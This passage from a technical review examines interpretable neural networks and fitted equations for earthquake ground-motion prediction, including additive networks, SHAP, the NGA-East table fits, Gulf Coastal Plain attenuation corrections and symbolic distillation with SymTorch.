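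BSSA14 fails it because of its nonlinear site term. At 10 km, soft soil with a VS30 of 200 m/s doubles the PGA of a magnitude 4.5 earthquake but raises that of a magnitude 6.5 earthquake by only 34%. The natural logarithms of these two factors are 0.70 and 0.29, and their difference, 0.41, is the interaction. An additive network has to use the same factor for both earthquakes. A factor of 1.64 would make its prediction 19% too low for the smaller earthquake and 23% too high for the larger one. Sreenath and colleagues left out nonlinear soil effects because including them would require a PGA predicted by another model as an input.

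### Why the split between terms is arbitrary

An additive network is meant to have terms that people can read, but different terms can give the same sum. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) explain this in *Curve Your Enthusiasm* with a target that equals one input, *X*₁, and doesn't depend on a second, *X*₂. If the two inputs are identical in every training example, then *X*₁, *X*₂, *X*₁/2 + *X*₂/2 and 3*X*₁ − 2*X*₂ all fit perfectly, although the last consists of two large terms that mostly cancel. Nothing in the data favors one fit over another, so which one the network learns depends on the random numbers that start the training. Statisticians call this problem concurvity.

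The ground-motion network has an exact case of it, because two of its sub-networks take the same distance as input, one as *R* and the other as ln *R*. The table uses BSSA14's spreading and anelastic coefficients for PGA at magnitude 6.5. In split B, the spreading curve includes half of the anelastic loss.

| Distance | Spreading, split A | Anelastic, split A | Spreading, split B | Anelastic, split B | Sum, both splits |
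|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | −1.73 | −0.08 | −1.77 | −0.04 | −1.81 |
| 100 km | −3.45 | −0.81 | −3.86 | −0.40 | −4.26 |
| 200 km | −3.97 | −1.62 | −4.78 | −0.81 | −5.59 |

The same trade-off is milder in BSSA14 because the two terms have fixed shapes that a regression could separate with enough recordings. A sub-network can learn almost any curve, so no amount of data would separate the two terms here. The monotonic constraints rule out only splits in which one of the curves rises with distance.

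Other terms overlap too. Where a station had no measured basin depth, the team calculated one from VS30, so the site and basin curves receive the same information there. BSSA14 avoids much of this overlap by using only the difference between a site's basin depth and the depth typical for its VS30. Beyond 1 km, ln(*M* ln *R*) equals ln *M* + ln(ln *R*), so curves in the magnitude and distance sub-networks can cancel a logarithmic curve added to the sub-network for the product. All the Japanese recordings come from earthquakes of magnitude 6.6 to 6.9, so Japan's regional offset may partly correct an error in the magnitude curve in that range.

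### What the penalty on correlated terms does

In the revised version, Sreenath and colleagues added a penalty that Siems and colleagues had proposed. For every pair of terms, the program calculates the correlation between their values over a batch of recordings. It averages the absolute correlations and adds the result, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the error that training minimises:

error + *λ* × average of |correlation(*fᵢ*, *fⱼ*)|

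In the example with two inputs, the penalty makes a network rely mainly on one of them, and which one is arbitrary if the inputs are identical. When Siems and colleagues used inputs with a correlation of 0.9, the networks more often relied on *X*₁, the one that mattered. They also trained 60 networks with the penalty and 60 without it on Californian house prices. The contributions of population and number of households largely cancelled each other without the penalty, but both were small with it. The penalty also made the importance of each input vary less from one random start to another, but raised the typical test error by about 10%.

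In the ground-motion network, the penalty made the terms more distinct, reducing the largest correlation between any two from 0.961 to 0.658. The square of a correlation is the share of one term's variance that a straight-line fit to the other can explain, and it fell from 92% to 43%.

Less correlated terms are not necessarily closer to the physics, because the true effects are correlated too. If recordings were spread evenly from 0 to 300 km, a logarithmic spreading term and a linear anelastic term would have a correlation of 0.87 even if both were exactly right. The correlation would be higher with fewer recordings close to the fault, as in this database. If a network's largest correlation is 0.658, at least one of the two curves probably departs from its textbook shape. The monotonic constraints also conflict with the correlation penalty, because two curves that both fall with distance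 always have a positive correlation. Training can bring that correlation to zero only by making one of the curves flat.

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, criticise the penalty for another reason. They applied it to a target that depends on the smaller of two strongly correlated inputs. As they increased *λ*, the correlation between the two terms fell, but the terms still had a curved relationship that ordinary correlation doesn't detect. In another example, a model with the three inputs that directly affected the target had a test error of 0.528. Replacing one of them with another input gave 0.539, but the curves led to a different interpretation. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing experts several models that fit about equally well. For ground motion, one could train the additive network from many random starts and plot the resulting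 anelastic curves together. A wide band would mean that the recordings do not determine the term.

### The measured price

To test the network, Sreenath and colleagues held out 15% of the earthquakes, about 144, with all their recordings. They trained a fully connected network for comparison and also tested BSSA14 and CB14, Campbell and Bozorgnia's equation from the same NGA-West2 project. The root mean square errors here are in natural log units.

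| Model | Mean squared error | Root mean square error | Fitted to these data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive network, first version | 0.5402 | 0.735 | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 0.5612 | 0.749 | Yes |
| Additive network, revised version | 0.6235 | 0.790 | Yes |
| CB14 | 0.88 | 0.938 | No |
| BSSA14 | 0.95 | 0.975 | No |

The revised additive network's squared error, which measures accuracy rather than fidelity, is 11% higher than the fully connected network's. Its root mean square error is 5% higher, so a typical prediction is wrong by a factor of 2.2 instead of 2.1.

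The additive form may account for little of this 11%. In the first version, which lacked the penalty on correlated terms, the additive network did 4% better than the fully connected one, a difference Sreenath and colleagues attributed to chance in the training. The fully connected network's error is the same in both versions, so it was probably not retrained when the additive network changed. Much of this 11% could therefore come from the penalty and the other revisions.

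The comparison has other weaknesses:

- The fully connected network did not receive *M* × ln *R* as an input. This matters little, since such a network can learn the product for itself.
- The networks used different settings for weighting the recordings. In the first version, changing only the training loss moved the additive network's error between 0.54 and 0.61, a range as large as the price.
- The errors are averages over all the intensity measures. The price could be near zero for PGA and much higher at long periods, or the reverse.
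- The fully connected network could learn nonlinear soil response and the additive one could not. An equation with a nonlinear site term, like BSSA14, would avoid that part of the cost.
- The test earthquakes were new to both networks, but many of the stations were not, which would flatter a fully connected network that had memorised stations.

The R² values in the first version also seem inconsistent with the errors. R² is one minus the squared error divided by the variance of the recordings, so on a fixed test set it should rise whenever the error falls. But the additive network with the lowest error, 0.5402, has an R² of 88.51%, while one with an error of 0.5932 has 88.59%. The listed values imply variances from 4.4 to 5.2, although the recordings should be the same. This might be because R² was calculated separately for each period and then averaged. If the test sets differed instead,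 differences of a few percent between the errors are only weak evidence that one network is more accurate than another.

Di Cecco made a cleaner measurement on the Californian house prices, using the same data and networks of matched size. The squared error was 0.370 for an ordinary network and about 0.39 for an additive one, a difference of 5%. A weak penalty on interactions removed 91% of them and raised the error by only 2%. On a small data set about wine, a moderate penalty lowered the error from 0.480 to 0.454, because the ordinary network had been fitting noise as interactions. These percentages can't be assumed to hold for earthquakes, but the same method, applied to a fully connected ground-motion network, would show how the error changes as interactions are removed.

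BSSA14's error of 0.95 doesn't show how much accuracy a fixed formula loses, because nobody refitted the equation to this database, which is 42% Turkish. Sreenath and colleagues fitted one small equation to these data to weight the recordings. It has seven coefficients and uses only magnitude and distance, with no site term, yet its squared error for PGA is 0.73. This figure includes recordings used in the fit and covers only PGA, so it is not strictly comparable with 0.95. Still, it suggests that much of BSSA14's disadvantage comes from its constants rather than its form.

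The revised network also has a lower sigma than the first version (0.68 to 0.89, depending on the intensity measure, compared with 0.74 to 0.95), although its test error is higher. Sigma is probably lower because Sreenath and colleagues weighted the residuals and described them with a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. The scale parameter of a Student-t distribution is smaller than its standard deviation, so a hazard analyst would need to know which of the two a published sigma represents.

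### Giving more weight to large, close earthquakes

Sreenath and colleagues accepted a somewhat higher average error in the revised version to reduce errors near large ruptures. Large, close earthquakes are so few that they hardly affect the average. A network can therefore have a low average error and still predict far too little shaking a few kilometres from a magnitude 7.8 rupture, where buildings collapse.

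Their solution is a loss function called HazBinLoss, which multiplies each squared error by a weight. They sort the recordings into a grid of magnitudes and distances. For each cell they calculate a rarity *B*, which is higher when the cell holds fewer recordings, and a hazard *H*, the PGA that the seven-coefficient equation predicts there relative to the highest in the grid. The two are combined as

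*w* = (1 − *α*)*B* + *αH*

An S-shaped curve then limits the final weight to between 0.12 and 0.88, so no recording can count more than about seven times as much as another. The weight depends only on rarity when *α* is 0 and only on hazard when it is 1.

The first version shows what the weights can achieve. The table gives root mean square errors for the additive network.

| Training | All test recordings | Magnitude 7 and above, within 50 km | Magnitude 7.8 and above, within 20 km |
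|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.77 | 0.82 | 1.15 |
| Hazard weights (*α* = 1) | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Unweighted, large close recordings withheld | 0.77 | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| Hazard weights, large close recordings withheld | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Very close to the largest ruptures, the typical error falls from a factor of 3.2 to a factor of 2.1, with no loss of accuracy on average. But the errors for large earthquakes in the first two rows include recordings used to train the network, and giving those recordings more weight in training is bound to make the network fit them better.

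The last two rows are a fairer test because the team removed all recordings of magnitude 6 and above within 100 km before training. The hazard weights still helped, though less at magnitude 7 and above. These figures are also noisy. Near the largest ruptures, the unweighted network did better when it had not been trained on the recordings than when it had. Those recordings all come from the few earthquakes of magnitude 7.8 or more in China, New Zealand and Turkey.

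### Which terms agree with BSSA14

Most of the learned curves resemble the terms that Boore and colleagues chose by hand for BSSA14. The magnitude curve rises steeply for small earthquakes and then bends, much like BSSA14's quadratic and hinge. The anelastic curve is nearly straight. Predicted shaking is weakest for normal faults, stronger for reverse faults and strongest for strike-slip faults. It weakens from soft soil to rock and levels off on hard rock, and deep basins amplify long-period shaking. The network also has a term for rupture depth, which BSSA14 lacks. At short periods, this term increases with depth to 10 km and then stays level.

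This agreement supports BSSA14's forms, since only the direction of some curves was fixed in advance. It is strongest for the overall effect of an input and weaker for individual terms that share an input. For example, the first version's spreading curve is roughly straight against ln *R* between 10 and 100 km and becomes steeper beyond that, where reflections from the base of the crust should make it less steep. A loss proportional to distance also steepens this way when plotted against ln *R*, so the spreading curve probably contains some of the anelastic attenuation, as in split B above.

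Sreenath and colleagues write that the site curve captures nonlinear site response, unlike BSSA14's straight line, because its slope varies with VS30. Readers can easily confuse this with the weakening of soil under strong shaking, a different kind of nonlinearity that the network does not model.

The clearest disagreement is for Turkey, where the network's anelastic term has a correlation of −0.993 with BSSA14's, so one term falls with distance while the other rises, both almost in a straight line. The monotonic constraint prevents the network's term from rising, so the rising term is presumably BSSA14's, whose regional correction gives Turkey a positive coefficient at longer periods. The network's curve is more plausible in this case.

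High positive correlations do not show that two terms agree in size, because a correlation does not depend on the size of a slope. An anelastic term that removes 5% of the shaking at 100 km correlates perfectly with one that removes 55%. A test of agreement would compare the total effect of distance, in natural log units, over a range of distances.

Sreenath and colleagues report that regions differ most for large, distant earthquakes. But the region term in their published equation adds the same amount to log shaking at every magnitude and distance, so the equation cannot produce this pattern. Either the trained network differs from the equation, or the plots are misleading. The team suggests linking region to the path terms in future work, which would let each region have its own rate of decay, as BSSA14 already does.

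### Two verdicts on SHAP

For fully connected networks, researchers often use SHAP, which splits the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. SHAP reveals the inputs one at a time, measures how much each changes the expected prediction, and averages those changes over every possible order. In *Data-driven analysis of crustal and subduction seismic environments*, Fayaz, Astroza and colleagues trained networks on about 2,000 recordings each from subduction earthquakes in Japan, subduction earthquakes in Chile and crustal earthquakes in California. Using SHAP, they found that the effects of magnitude and rupture distance differed significantly among the three settings. Some of that difference could come from the data, because an input's average SHAP value is larger when the input varies over a wider range.

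SHAP can rarely be checked against known contributions, but an additive network makes this possible. In the first version, Sreenath and colleagues compared the average absolute size of each term with its average absolute SHAP value. The two were close for a few terms, such as magnitude and site stiffness, but the SHAP values were much lower for most of the others. They concluded that SHAP systematically underestimates contributions and is at best an approximation to the model. In the later version, they say instead that SHAP cannot properly be applied to this model.

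Both statements seem too strong. Bordt and von Luxburg showed in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) that SHAP values are combinations of the terms into which a model can be split. Di Cecco explains that for an additive model, the common "interventional" kind of SHAP, which varies each input independently of the rest, gives every input exactly its own curve minus that curve's average, even when the inputs are correlated. The ground-motion network is additive except for its fault-type sub-network, which shares information with the magnitude sub-network.

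Subtracting the average may explain the apparent underestimate. Suppose the spreading term is −2, −3 and −4 at three stations, so its average absolute size is 3. Its SHAP values are then +1, 0 and −1, with an average absolute size of 0.67. Both sizes are valid, because adding 3 to the spreading term and subtracting 3 from the network's constant would not change any prediction. Zhang and colleagues describe this freedom to move constants as the most obvious ambiguity in additive models. It probably matters here, because the average log PGA in such data is far below zero while the network's constant is small, so the terms must contain most of the average.

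Even correct SHAP values would not show what each term means physically, because they would reflect whatever split between terms the network had learned. In the table of distance terms above, SHAP would attribute twice as much of the variation to anelastic attenuation in split A as in split B, though the predictions are identical.

### Starting from a published equation

In *A novel physics-constrained neural network* (2025), researchers at Harbin Institute of Technology and Hong Kong Polytechnic University describe a stricter design. They arrange a network's connections, parameters and activation functions so that it has the same mathematical form as an established ground-motion equation. Training then refines the equation's coefficients and can fill in components that are biased or unknown.

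BSSA14's path term could be built as such a network. One node would calculate √(*R*² + *h*²) and the next would take its logarithm. The trainable weights would be *h*, the spreading slope and the anelastic coefficient, which an analyst could read off after training. All the terms would survive because the designers put them there. The logarithm and the straight line would also have fixed shapes, which removes the exact ambiguity between free curves, although scattered data would still leave the slope and the anelastic coefficient poorly determined.

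The developers say that training could find the globally optimal coefficients. Ordinary training does not guarantee this when a coefficient such as *h* is inside a square root and a logarithm, because it can stop at a local optimum. Nonlinear regression fits the same coefficients to the same data and has the same weakness. If the network outperforms a published equation, the gain could therefore come entirely from refitting the coefficients.

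## The NGA-East tables rewritten as an equation

The standard ground-motion models for central and eastern North America are tables of numbers, and like a fully connected network, they have no terms to read or adjust. Ramos-Sepúlveda (2024), in *Data-Informed Earthquake Ground Motion Characterization in Central and Eastern North America*, fitted an equation to them to get physically meaningful parameters that she could change when predictions disagreed with new recordings. This is distillation in the strict sense, since the equation is fitted to the output of another model. It is easier than distilling most networks because each table has only two inputs, magnitude and rupture distance.

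### How NGA-East produced tables

NGA-East is the counterpart of NGA-West2 for central and eastern North America. The region has many recordings of small and moderate earthquakes, mostly distant ones, but few of large earthquakes, so hazard analysts need a set of models that covers the range of plausible predictions. Published models may leave gaps in that range or duplicate each other. Goulet, Al Atik and colleagues describe how the project dealt with this problem in *The NGA-East Ground Motion Characterization (GMC) Model*.

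The team began with "seed" models, including new ones from ten research groups. Their example for a magnitude 6 earthquake at 200 km starts from 18 predictions. They treated each model as a list of predicted values, one for every combination of magnitude and distance. They used the variances and correlations of these lists to generate many new lists, and rejected any that broke rules of physical plausibility.

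Next they plotted all the models on a Sammon's map, a flat diagram that places models with similar predictions close together. They drew an ellipse on the map, divided it into 17 cells and derived one representative model from each. Between 1 and 10 Hz, 80% of a representative model's weight depends on how many generated models fell in its cell and 20% on agreement with recordings. At other frequencies the weight depends only on the number of models in the cell.

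The 17 models therefore have no equations, even though some of the seed models did. The weighted mean of the 17 is called the central branch. *NGA-East Ground-Motion Characterization model part I* (Goulet, Bozorgnia and colleagues, 2021) gives the range of use as magnitudes 4.0 to 8.2 and distances up to 1,500 km, on very hard rock. Analysts add a separate site model for softer ground.

An analyst can correct some errors in the NGA-East tables without rewriting them as an equation. *Calibration of NGA-East GMMs and Site Amplification Models Against CENA Ground Motions* (Centella, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that the tables, combined with the recommended site model, predict too much shaking at short periods and too little at long ones. A single factor for each period can remove such an error, and *Data-driven adjustments for combined use of NGA-East* (Ramos-Sepulveda, Stewart and colleagues,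 2024) provides a set of these factors. An error that changes with distance is harder to interpret, because the tables have no coefficients for geometric spreading or anelastic attenuation to compare it with.

### The functional form

Ramos-Sepúlveda adapted the form of a 2015 equation by Yenier and Atkinson, one of the seed models. That gave the fit a head start, since the tables descend partly from an equation of the same shape. The equation has three parts:

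ln *Y* = source + spreading + *γ* Rrup

Rrup is the rupture distance, and *γ* is the anelastic coefficient. The source part has the same shape as in BSSA14, a quadratic in magnitude up to a hinge and a straight line above it. Its constant is *e*₀, and the line's slope is *e*₃. The hinge is at magnitude 5.1 for PGA and rises to 5.8 at a period of ten seconds. The equation has no site part because the tables describe a single kind of rock.

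The spreading part is more elaborate than BSSA14's:

spreading = ln *Z* + (*b*₄ + *b*₅*M*) ln(*R*/*R*ref)

*R* = √(Rrup² + *h*²), *R*ref = √(1 + *h*²) and *h* = *h*₀ + 10^(*h*₁ + *h*₂*M*)

*Z* falls as *R* to the power −1.3 out to 60 km, the range where direct waves from the source dominate. The power changes to *b*₂ between 60 and 170 km, because reflections and refractions from the base of the crust disrupt the decay, and to *b*₃ beyond 170 km. The three segments join without a jump. The second term lets the slope depend on magnitude. The length *h* produces saturation near the source and grows with magnitude, from 5.5 km at magnitude 5 to 7.5 km at magnitude 6 for PGA.

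For a magnitude 5 earthquake at 300 km, the equation gives this PGA:

| Part | Natural log |
|---|---|
| Source | +1.651 |
| Spreading to 60 km | −5.323 |
| Spreading from 60 to 170 km | −0.792 |
| Spreading from 170 to 300 km | −0.511 |
| Magnitude-dependent spreading | −0.795 |
| Anelastic attenuation | −0.981 |
| Total | −6.75, or 0.0012 g |

The published table lists 13 coefficients for each of 26 intensity measures, or 338 in total. The power −1.3 and the distances 60 and 170 km are the same for all 26 measures.

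### Why the fit took four steps

Even though the tables have no scatter, coefficients fitted all at once can trade off against each other, because different combinations produce almost the same curve. This would not matter if only the predictions counted, but Ramos-Sepúlveda wanted to adjust individual coefficients afterwards. She therefore fitted them in four stages, each using distances where certain coefficients have the most effect. All the stages used magnitudes up to 6.

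1. Using distances up to 60 km, she estimated the near-source length *h*, the first spreading slope and a first value of the constant *e*₀. She held *b*₅ at Yenier and Atkinson's value.
2. Using distances from 60 to 600 km, she kept those near-source values and estimated the middle slope, *b*₂.
3. Using all distances up to 600 km, she replaced the borrowed *b*₅ with a fitted value and let *e*₀ change to compensate.
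4. Using the same distances, she estimated the far slope *b*₃ and the final values of *γ*, *b*₄ and the source coefficients.

Other coefficients also varied during the early stages, but she discarded those values. She also bounded the coefficients above and below so that they could not take implausible values that cancel each other out. The near-source length and the first slope were the hardest to determine. Afterwards she averaged each coefficient over three neighbouring periods and adjusted some by hand where the predicted spectrum had unphysical corners.

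The stages did not remove every trade-off. Spectral acceleration at 0.01 seconds is nearly the same quantity as PGA, because so stiff an oscillator moves almost exactly with the ground. Yet the two have quite different distance coefficients:

| | PGA | 0.01 s |
|---|---|---|
| Far spreading slope, *b*₃ | −0.90 | −1.20 |
| Anelastic coefficient, *γ* | −0.00327 | −0.00235 |
| Factor by which shaking falls from 170 to 600 km, magnitude 5 | 16.3 | 16.9 |
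| Share of that fall (in logs) due to the anelastic term | 50% | 36% |

The total decay agrees within 4%, but the anelastic coefficient is 39% larger for PGA. The rock cannot explain this difference, which shows that even noise-free values only loosely determine how much of the decay is due to spreading and how much to absorption.

### How closely the equation matches the tables

Ramos-Sepúlveda measured misfit as the natural log of the ratio of the table's value to the equation's. For the central branch, the misfit is generally 0.1 or less (about 10%) between magnitudes 4 and 6, and averages about zero.

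The size of the misfit varies. After the second step, the fit at a period of 0.1 seconds was almost exact beyond 60 km. The last step, which had to fit all distances together, increased the errors. The tables change slope between 60 and 120 km, which is hard to match because the equation has a single slope from 60 to 170 km. Ramos-Sepúlveda also reports large misfits within 60 km, where the fit depends on the coefficients that she found hardest to estimate.

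She checked accuracy as well as fidelity by comparing both the table and the equation with the recordings. Their average residuals at each period differed by less than the statistical uncertainty. The equation was therefore nearly as accurate on average as the table for these recordings, with similar average errors.

She then fitted the same form separately to each of the 17 models. Most misfits were within 10% at distances from 8 to 400 km, and larger outside that range. None of the 17 fits was consistently too high or too low across all distances, though some were worse than the fit to the central branch.

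These fits also help explain the Sammon's map. NGA-East had arranged the models only by their predictions, so the map's directions had no built-in meaning. When Ramos-Sepúlveda coloured each model by its fitted coefficients, the constant *e*₀ increased from left to right, the magnitude coefficients changed along one diagonal, and the distance coefficients changed along the other. An analyst can therefore say that one model's predictions grow more strongly with magnitude than another's, instead of comparing thousands of table entries.

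### A physical model fitted to the same tables

In *The Estimation of Seismic Parameters for Updating Ground Motion Models for Central*, Pezeshk and Assadollahi (2022) fitted a point-source model, rather than an equation, to the NGA-East medians. This model treats the earthquake as a single point that emits waves with a known spectrum, then multiplies that spectrum by the effects of the path and the site. The adjustable quantities include a stress parameter, which controls the strength of rapid shaking, and a quality factor *Q*, which is higher where the rock absorbs less energy. A further calculation converts the result to spectral acceleration.

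A genetic algorithm, which evolves sets of values much as PySR evolves formulas, searched for the set with the smallest squared misfit. Pezeshk and Assadollahi limited each quantity it estimated to a realistic range, for the same reason that Ramos-Sepúlveda set bounds. They fixed other quantities, such as how the duration of shaking increases with distance, because estimating everything together would have prevented the search from settling on a solution.

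They report that most predictions are within 10% of the NGA-East medians for magnitudes 4 to 8 and distances of 1 to 300 km. None differs by more than 25% at magnitude 6 and above, but some differ by up to 40% for smaller earthquakes within 10 km. The true differences may be larger, because the plots use base-10 logarithms and seem to mark the limits at 0.1 and 0.25, which would correspond to 26% and 78% rather than the 10% and 25% given in the text.

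In *An Equivalent Point-Source Stochastic Simulation of the NGA-East Ground-Motion Models*, Assadollahi and Pezeshk (2023) extended the distances to 1,000 km. They also checked beforehand that each parameter had a distinct effect on the predictions, which is a direct way to look for trade-offs. Pezeshk and colleagues published a later version in 2024. Ramos-Sepúlveda found its misfits similar to those of her equation, generally between −0.15 and 0.15 in natural log units, compared with 0.1 for hers.

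The 2022 model covers large earthquakes by using different parameters at each magnitude. It has seven parameters for each of nine magnitudes, plus a near-source spreading slope for each magnitude at each of 25 frequencies, which makes 288 numbers in all. An analyst has to interpolate between them. Some of the variation is hard to explain physically. For example, the base value of *Q* moves between 429 and 499 with no steady trend, although the rock is the same whatever the earthquake's size. Pezeshk and Assadollahi warn that the spreading slopes trade off with one another and that *Q* depends strongly on the slopes chosen for long distances, so they recommend using the parameters as a set. That suits their purpose of simulating shaking, but it means that adjusting one parameter alone is risky.

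Seismologists had made similar fits before. Pezeshk and Assadollahi cite 2006 work in which Scherbaum and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to match point-source models to published equations. Zandieh, Pezeshk and Campbell (2018), in *An equivalent point-source stochastic simulation of the NGA-west2 ground-motion prediction equations*, did the same for the western equations, and their model generally agreed with them to within 10%. The Southwestern United States study for the Palo Verde and Diablo Canyon nuclear plants, set out in GeoPentech's *Southwestern United States Ground Motion Characterization SSHAC Level 3 Project Plan* (2014), also used a common form.

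Tables are still used for new models. The model for the western United States that Stovall, Weaver and Munson present in *SSHAC Level 1 Demonstration Project* again consists of 17 tabulated medians.

### Magnitudes above 6

Ramos-Sepúlveda advises against using her equation above magnitude 6. When she extended it to magnitude 8.2, it predicted more shaking than the tables at most distances. The equation uses the same slope, *e*₃, for every magnitude above the hinge, but for most periods she fitted that slope using only magnitudes 5.1 to 6. For PGA at 20 km, the equation gives 0.22 g at magnitude 6, 0.57 g at magnitude 7 and 1.29 g at magnitude 8.

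These magnitudes matter most for the design of important structures, and the tables cover them. She could have included them in the fit, since a student equation can be fitted to any output of its teacher. She left them out because she wanted to compare the equation with recordings, and the region has none above magnitude 6. Fitting a wider range would probably have required a more flexible magnitude term or worsened the match to the tables in the range the recordings cover.

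Her solution was to use the equation only to find a correction, and then apply that correction to the original table:

ln *Y* = ln(table value) + Δ*γ* × Rrup

Here Δ*γ* is the change in the anelastic coefficient. The increase in ground motion with magnitude still comes from the table, so the equation's errors above magnitude 6 don't affect the prediction. This approach assumes that rock absorbs the same fraction of energy per kilometre in large and small earthquakes, which the BSSA14 team checked only up to magnitude 5.

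### Correcting attenuation in the Gulf Coastal Plain

The correction came from a study of regional differences. Ramos-Sepúlveda divided central and eastern North America into the Gulf Coastal Plain, the Atlantic Coastal Plain, two ancient geological zones called Yavapai and Mazatzal, and the rest. She left out earthquakes in Texas, Oklahoma and Kansas, where the geology and the recorded shaking are unusual.

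She calculated residuals from the equation, removed each earthquake's shared offset and fitted the remainders with

remainder = constant + Δ*γ* × Rrup

Many paths cross more than one region, so Δ*γ* for a recording is an average of the regional values, weighted by the share of the path in each. If 60% of a path lies in the Gulf Coastal Plain, that region's value gets 60% of the weight.

Only the Gulf Coastal Plain had a persistent trend. Beyond about 200 km, its short-period recordings fell further below the predictions as distance increased. Faster absorption is plausible there because the rocks beneath the plain include salt formations that other researchers have linked to strong attenuation. The recordings come mainly from the plain's northern edge, so the correction is less certain farther south. Ramos-Sepúlveda merged the other regions into one group, whose values stayed close to zero.

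The table shows her published correction for a path of 300 km entirely within the plain.

| Measure | *γ* | Δ*γ* | Change in predicted shaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGA | −0.00327 | −0.00115 | −29% |
| 0.1 s | −0.00480 | −0.00240 | −51% |
| 0.3 s | −0.00321 | −0.00121 | −30% |
| 1 s | −0.00135 | −0.00015 | −4% |
| 2 s | −0.00100 | +0.00033 | +10% |

NGA-East already included two corrections for this region. One lowers the log of the shaking by 0.00221 for every kilometre beyond the first 100, which reduces shaking over the same path by 36% at every period. The new correction is larger at periods near 0.1 seconds and much smaller at long ones, as expected from anelastic attenuation. After it was applied, the average residuals no longer changed with distance.

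Ramos-Sepúlveda had already seen this trend in residuals from the table, so the equation was not needed to find it, and the final correction is added to the table's values. Centella and colleagues used residuals to make separate corrections for magnitude, distance and site conditions in Texas, Oklahoma and Kansas without first fitting an equation to the table. The equation's main contribution was *γ*, a starting value against which to judge the change, Δ*γ*. Ramos-Sepúlveda required *γ* + Δ*γ* never to be positive. BSSA14's correction for China and Turkey fails this test at longer periods.

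Attributing the error to the anelastic term is also partly a choice. The Gulf Coastal Plain has deep sediments, which can weaken rapid shaking both along the path and beneath the station. *Sediment thickness map United States Atlantic and Gulf Coastal Plain strata* (2024) notes that NGA-East's path corrections reduce the scatter and can also account for attenuation in the sediments. *A New Ground Motion Model for Coastal Plain Region of the U.S* instead corrects the NGA-East median with factors for sediment thickness and distance. Ramos-Sepúlveda separated the two effects by correcting for the path first, then fitting a sediment-depth term to what remained at each station.

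The same method works in regions with more recordings. Buckreis and Stewart's *Subregional Anelastic Attenuation Model for California* lets attenuation vary among parts of California and appreciably reduces the scatter beyond 100 km, relative to an NGA-West2 equation.

The published Gulf correction has a flaw that comes from the earlier trade-off between spreading and absorption. The raw regression values jumped from period to period, so Ramos-Sepúlveda smoothed them heavily and adjusted the short periods by eye. She set *γ* + Δ*γ* to the same value, −0.00442, for PGA and for spectral acceleration at 0.01 seconds, which seems reasonable because the two quantities are nearly identical. But the starting values of *γ* differ, because the spreading term accounts for more of the fitted decay at 0.01 seconds. Δ*γ* is therefore −0.00115 for PGA and −0.00207 at 0.01 seconds.

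Adding these corrections to the tables lowers PGA at 300 km by 29% and spectral acceleration at 0.01 seconds by 46%, though the two should change by almost the same amount. Matching the values of Δ*γ* instead of the sums would have kept them consistent, because the tables already contain the full decay with distance, regardless of how the equation divides it.

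## Fitting an equation to a trained network's outputs

Ramos-Sepúlveda chose the form of her equation before fitting it to the NGA-East tables. Symbolic regression can search for the form as well as the coefficients, and it can fit a neural network's outputs as easily as the values in a table. Researchers have distilled networks into equations this way for simulated particles, heat flow and a robot arm. As of late 2026, no published study appears to have distilled a trained ground-motion network into a short equation and reported how closely the equation matches the network.

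Some studies come close to fitting an equation to a trained network's outputs. Gandomi (2016) trained a network on recordings of 36 earthquakes and converted it into an explicit formula for PGA. Khosravikia, Clayton and Nagy, in *Artificial Neural Network-Based Framework for Developing Ground-Motion Models*, present models for Oklahoma, Kansas and Texas as equations. But writing out a network's weights also gives an equation, as the European example showed, and it is usually too long to read. The network in *Ground motion prediction model using artificial neural network* (Raghukanth and Dhanya, 2017), trained on 13,552 NGA-West2 recordings, has 192 weights and constants. Chen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues found shorter equations, but they fitted them to the recordings rather than to a trained network. The evidence on distillation therefore has to come from other fields.

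### How SymTorch distils a network

Tan and colleagues released SymTorch, a program that distils networks built with the programming library PyTorch into formulas. The user chooses a whole network or one part of it and runs sample data through it, while SymTorch records its inputs and outputs. PySR, the formula search described earlier, then runs a separate search for each output, looking for formulas that compute it from the inputs. The user picks one formula from the resulting list and can replace the original part of the network with it, then retrain the rest.

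The list shows how much the error falls with each increase in a formula's length. The formulas were fitted to a network that learned an inverse-square force between particles. Δ*x* and Δ*y* are the horizontal and vertical separations of two particles, *r* is the distance between them, and *m*₂ is the mass of the particle exerting the force. The formulas omit constants that multiply the whole expression or are added to it.

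| Length | Formula | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | 0.0888 | |
| 10 | 1/[*r*(*r* + Δ*x*)] | 0.0843 | 0.04 |
| 12 | Δ*x*/*r*³ | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | *m*₂Δ*x*/*r*³ | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | *m*₂(Δ*x* + Δ*y*)/*r*³ | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | *m*₂(Δ*x* + 0.59Δ*y*)/*r*³ | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | (*m*₂ + 0.06)(Δ*x* + 0.59Δ*y*)/*r*³ | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

PySR's default rule picks the formula of length 18, which has the highest score. Its score is only slightly higher than that of the formula of length 16, which has twice the error. Stopping early is risky, because the error falls by only 5% over the first ten steps of length and then by 85% over the next eight.

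A faithful formula can also be longer than the true one. Tan and colleagues asked a small language model to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit and to add and multiply three-digit numbers, then used PySR to fit formulas to its answers. PySR's lists of candidates included the correct formulas, but the ones selected by its rule were longer and had odd extra terms. They take this to mean that the model was mostly right but made some systematic errors.

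### Recovering formulas that were already known

The particle test used graph networks, which have a separate part for each step of the calculation. One part takes the properties of two particles and returns a list of numbers called a message. The network adds the messages that reach each particle, and a second part turns the sum into an acceleration. If the network has learned the physics, the message should be the force between the two particles, possibly with its horizontal and vertical components mixed.

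Tan and colleagues simulated four kinds of force in two dimensions and distilled the two most important numbers in each message into formulas, giving eight formulas to recover per network design. They counted a formula as correct if it had the right form, even if it contained a small extra constant or only one of the two directions.

| Design | Correct formulas, out of 8 | Prediction error for the inverse-square force |
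|---|---|---|
| 100 numbers per message | 4 | 24.1 |
| 2 numbers per message | 8 | 25.3 |
| 100 numbers, reduced to 2 during training | 8 | 23.8 |
| 100 numbers, with a penalty on their size | 6 | 21.7 |
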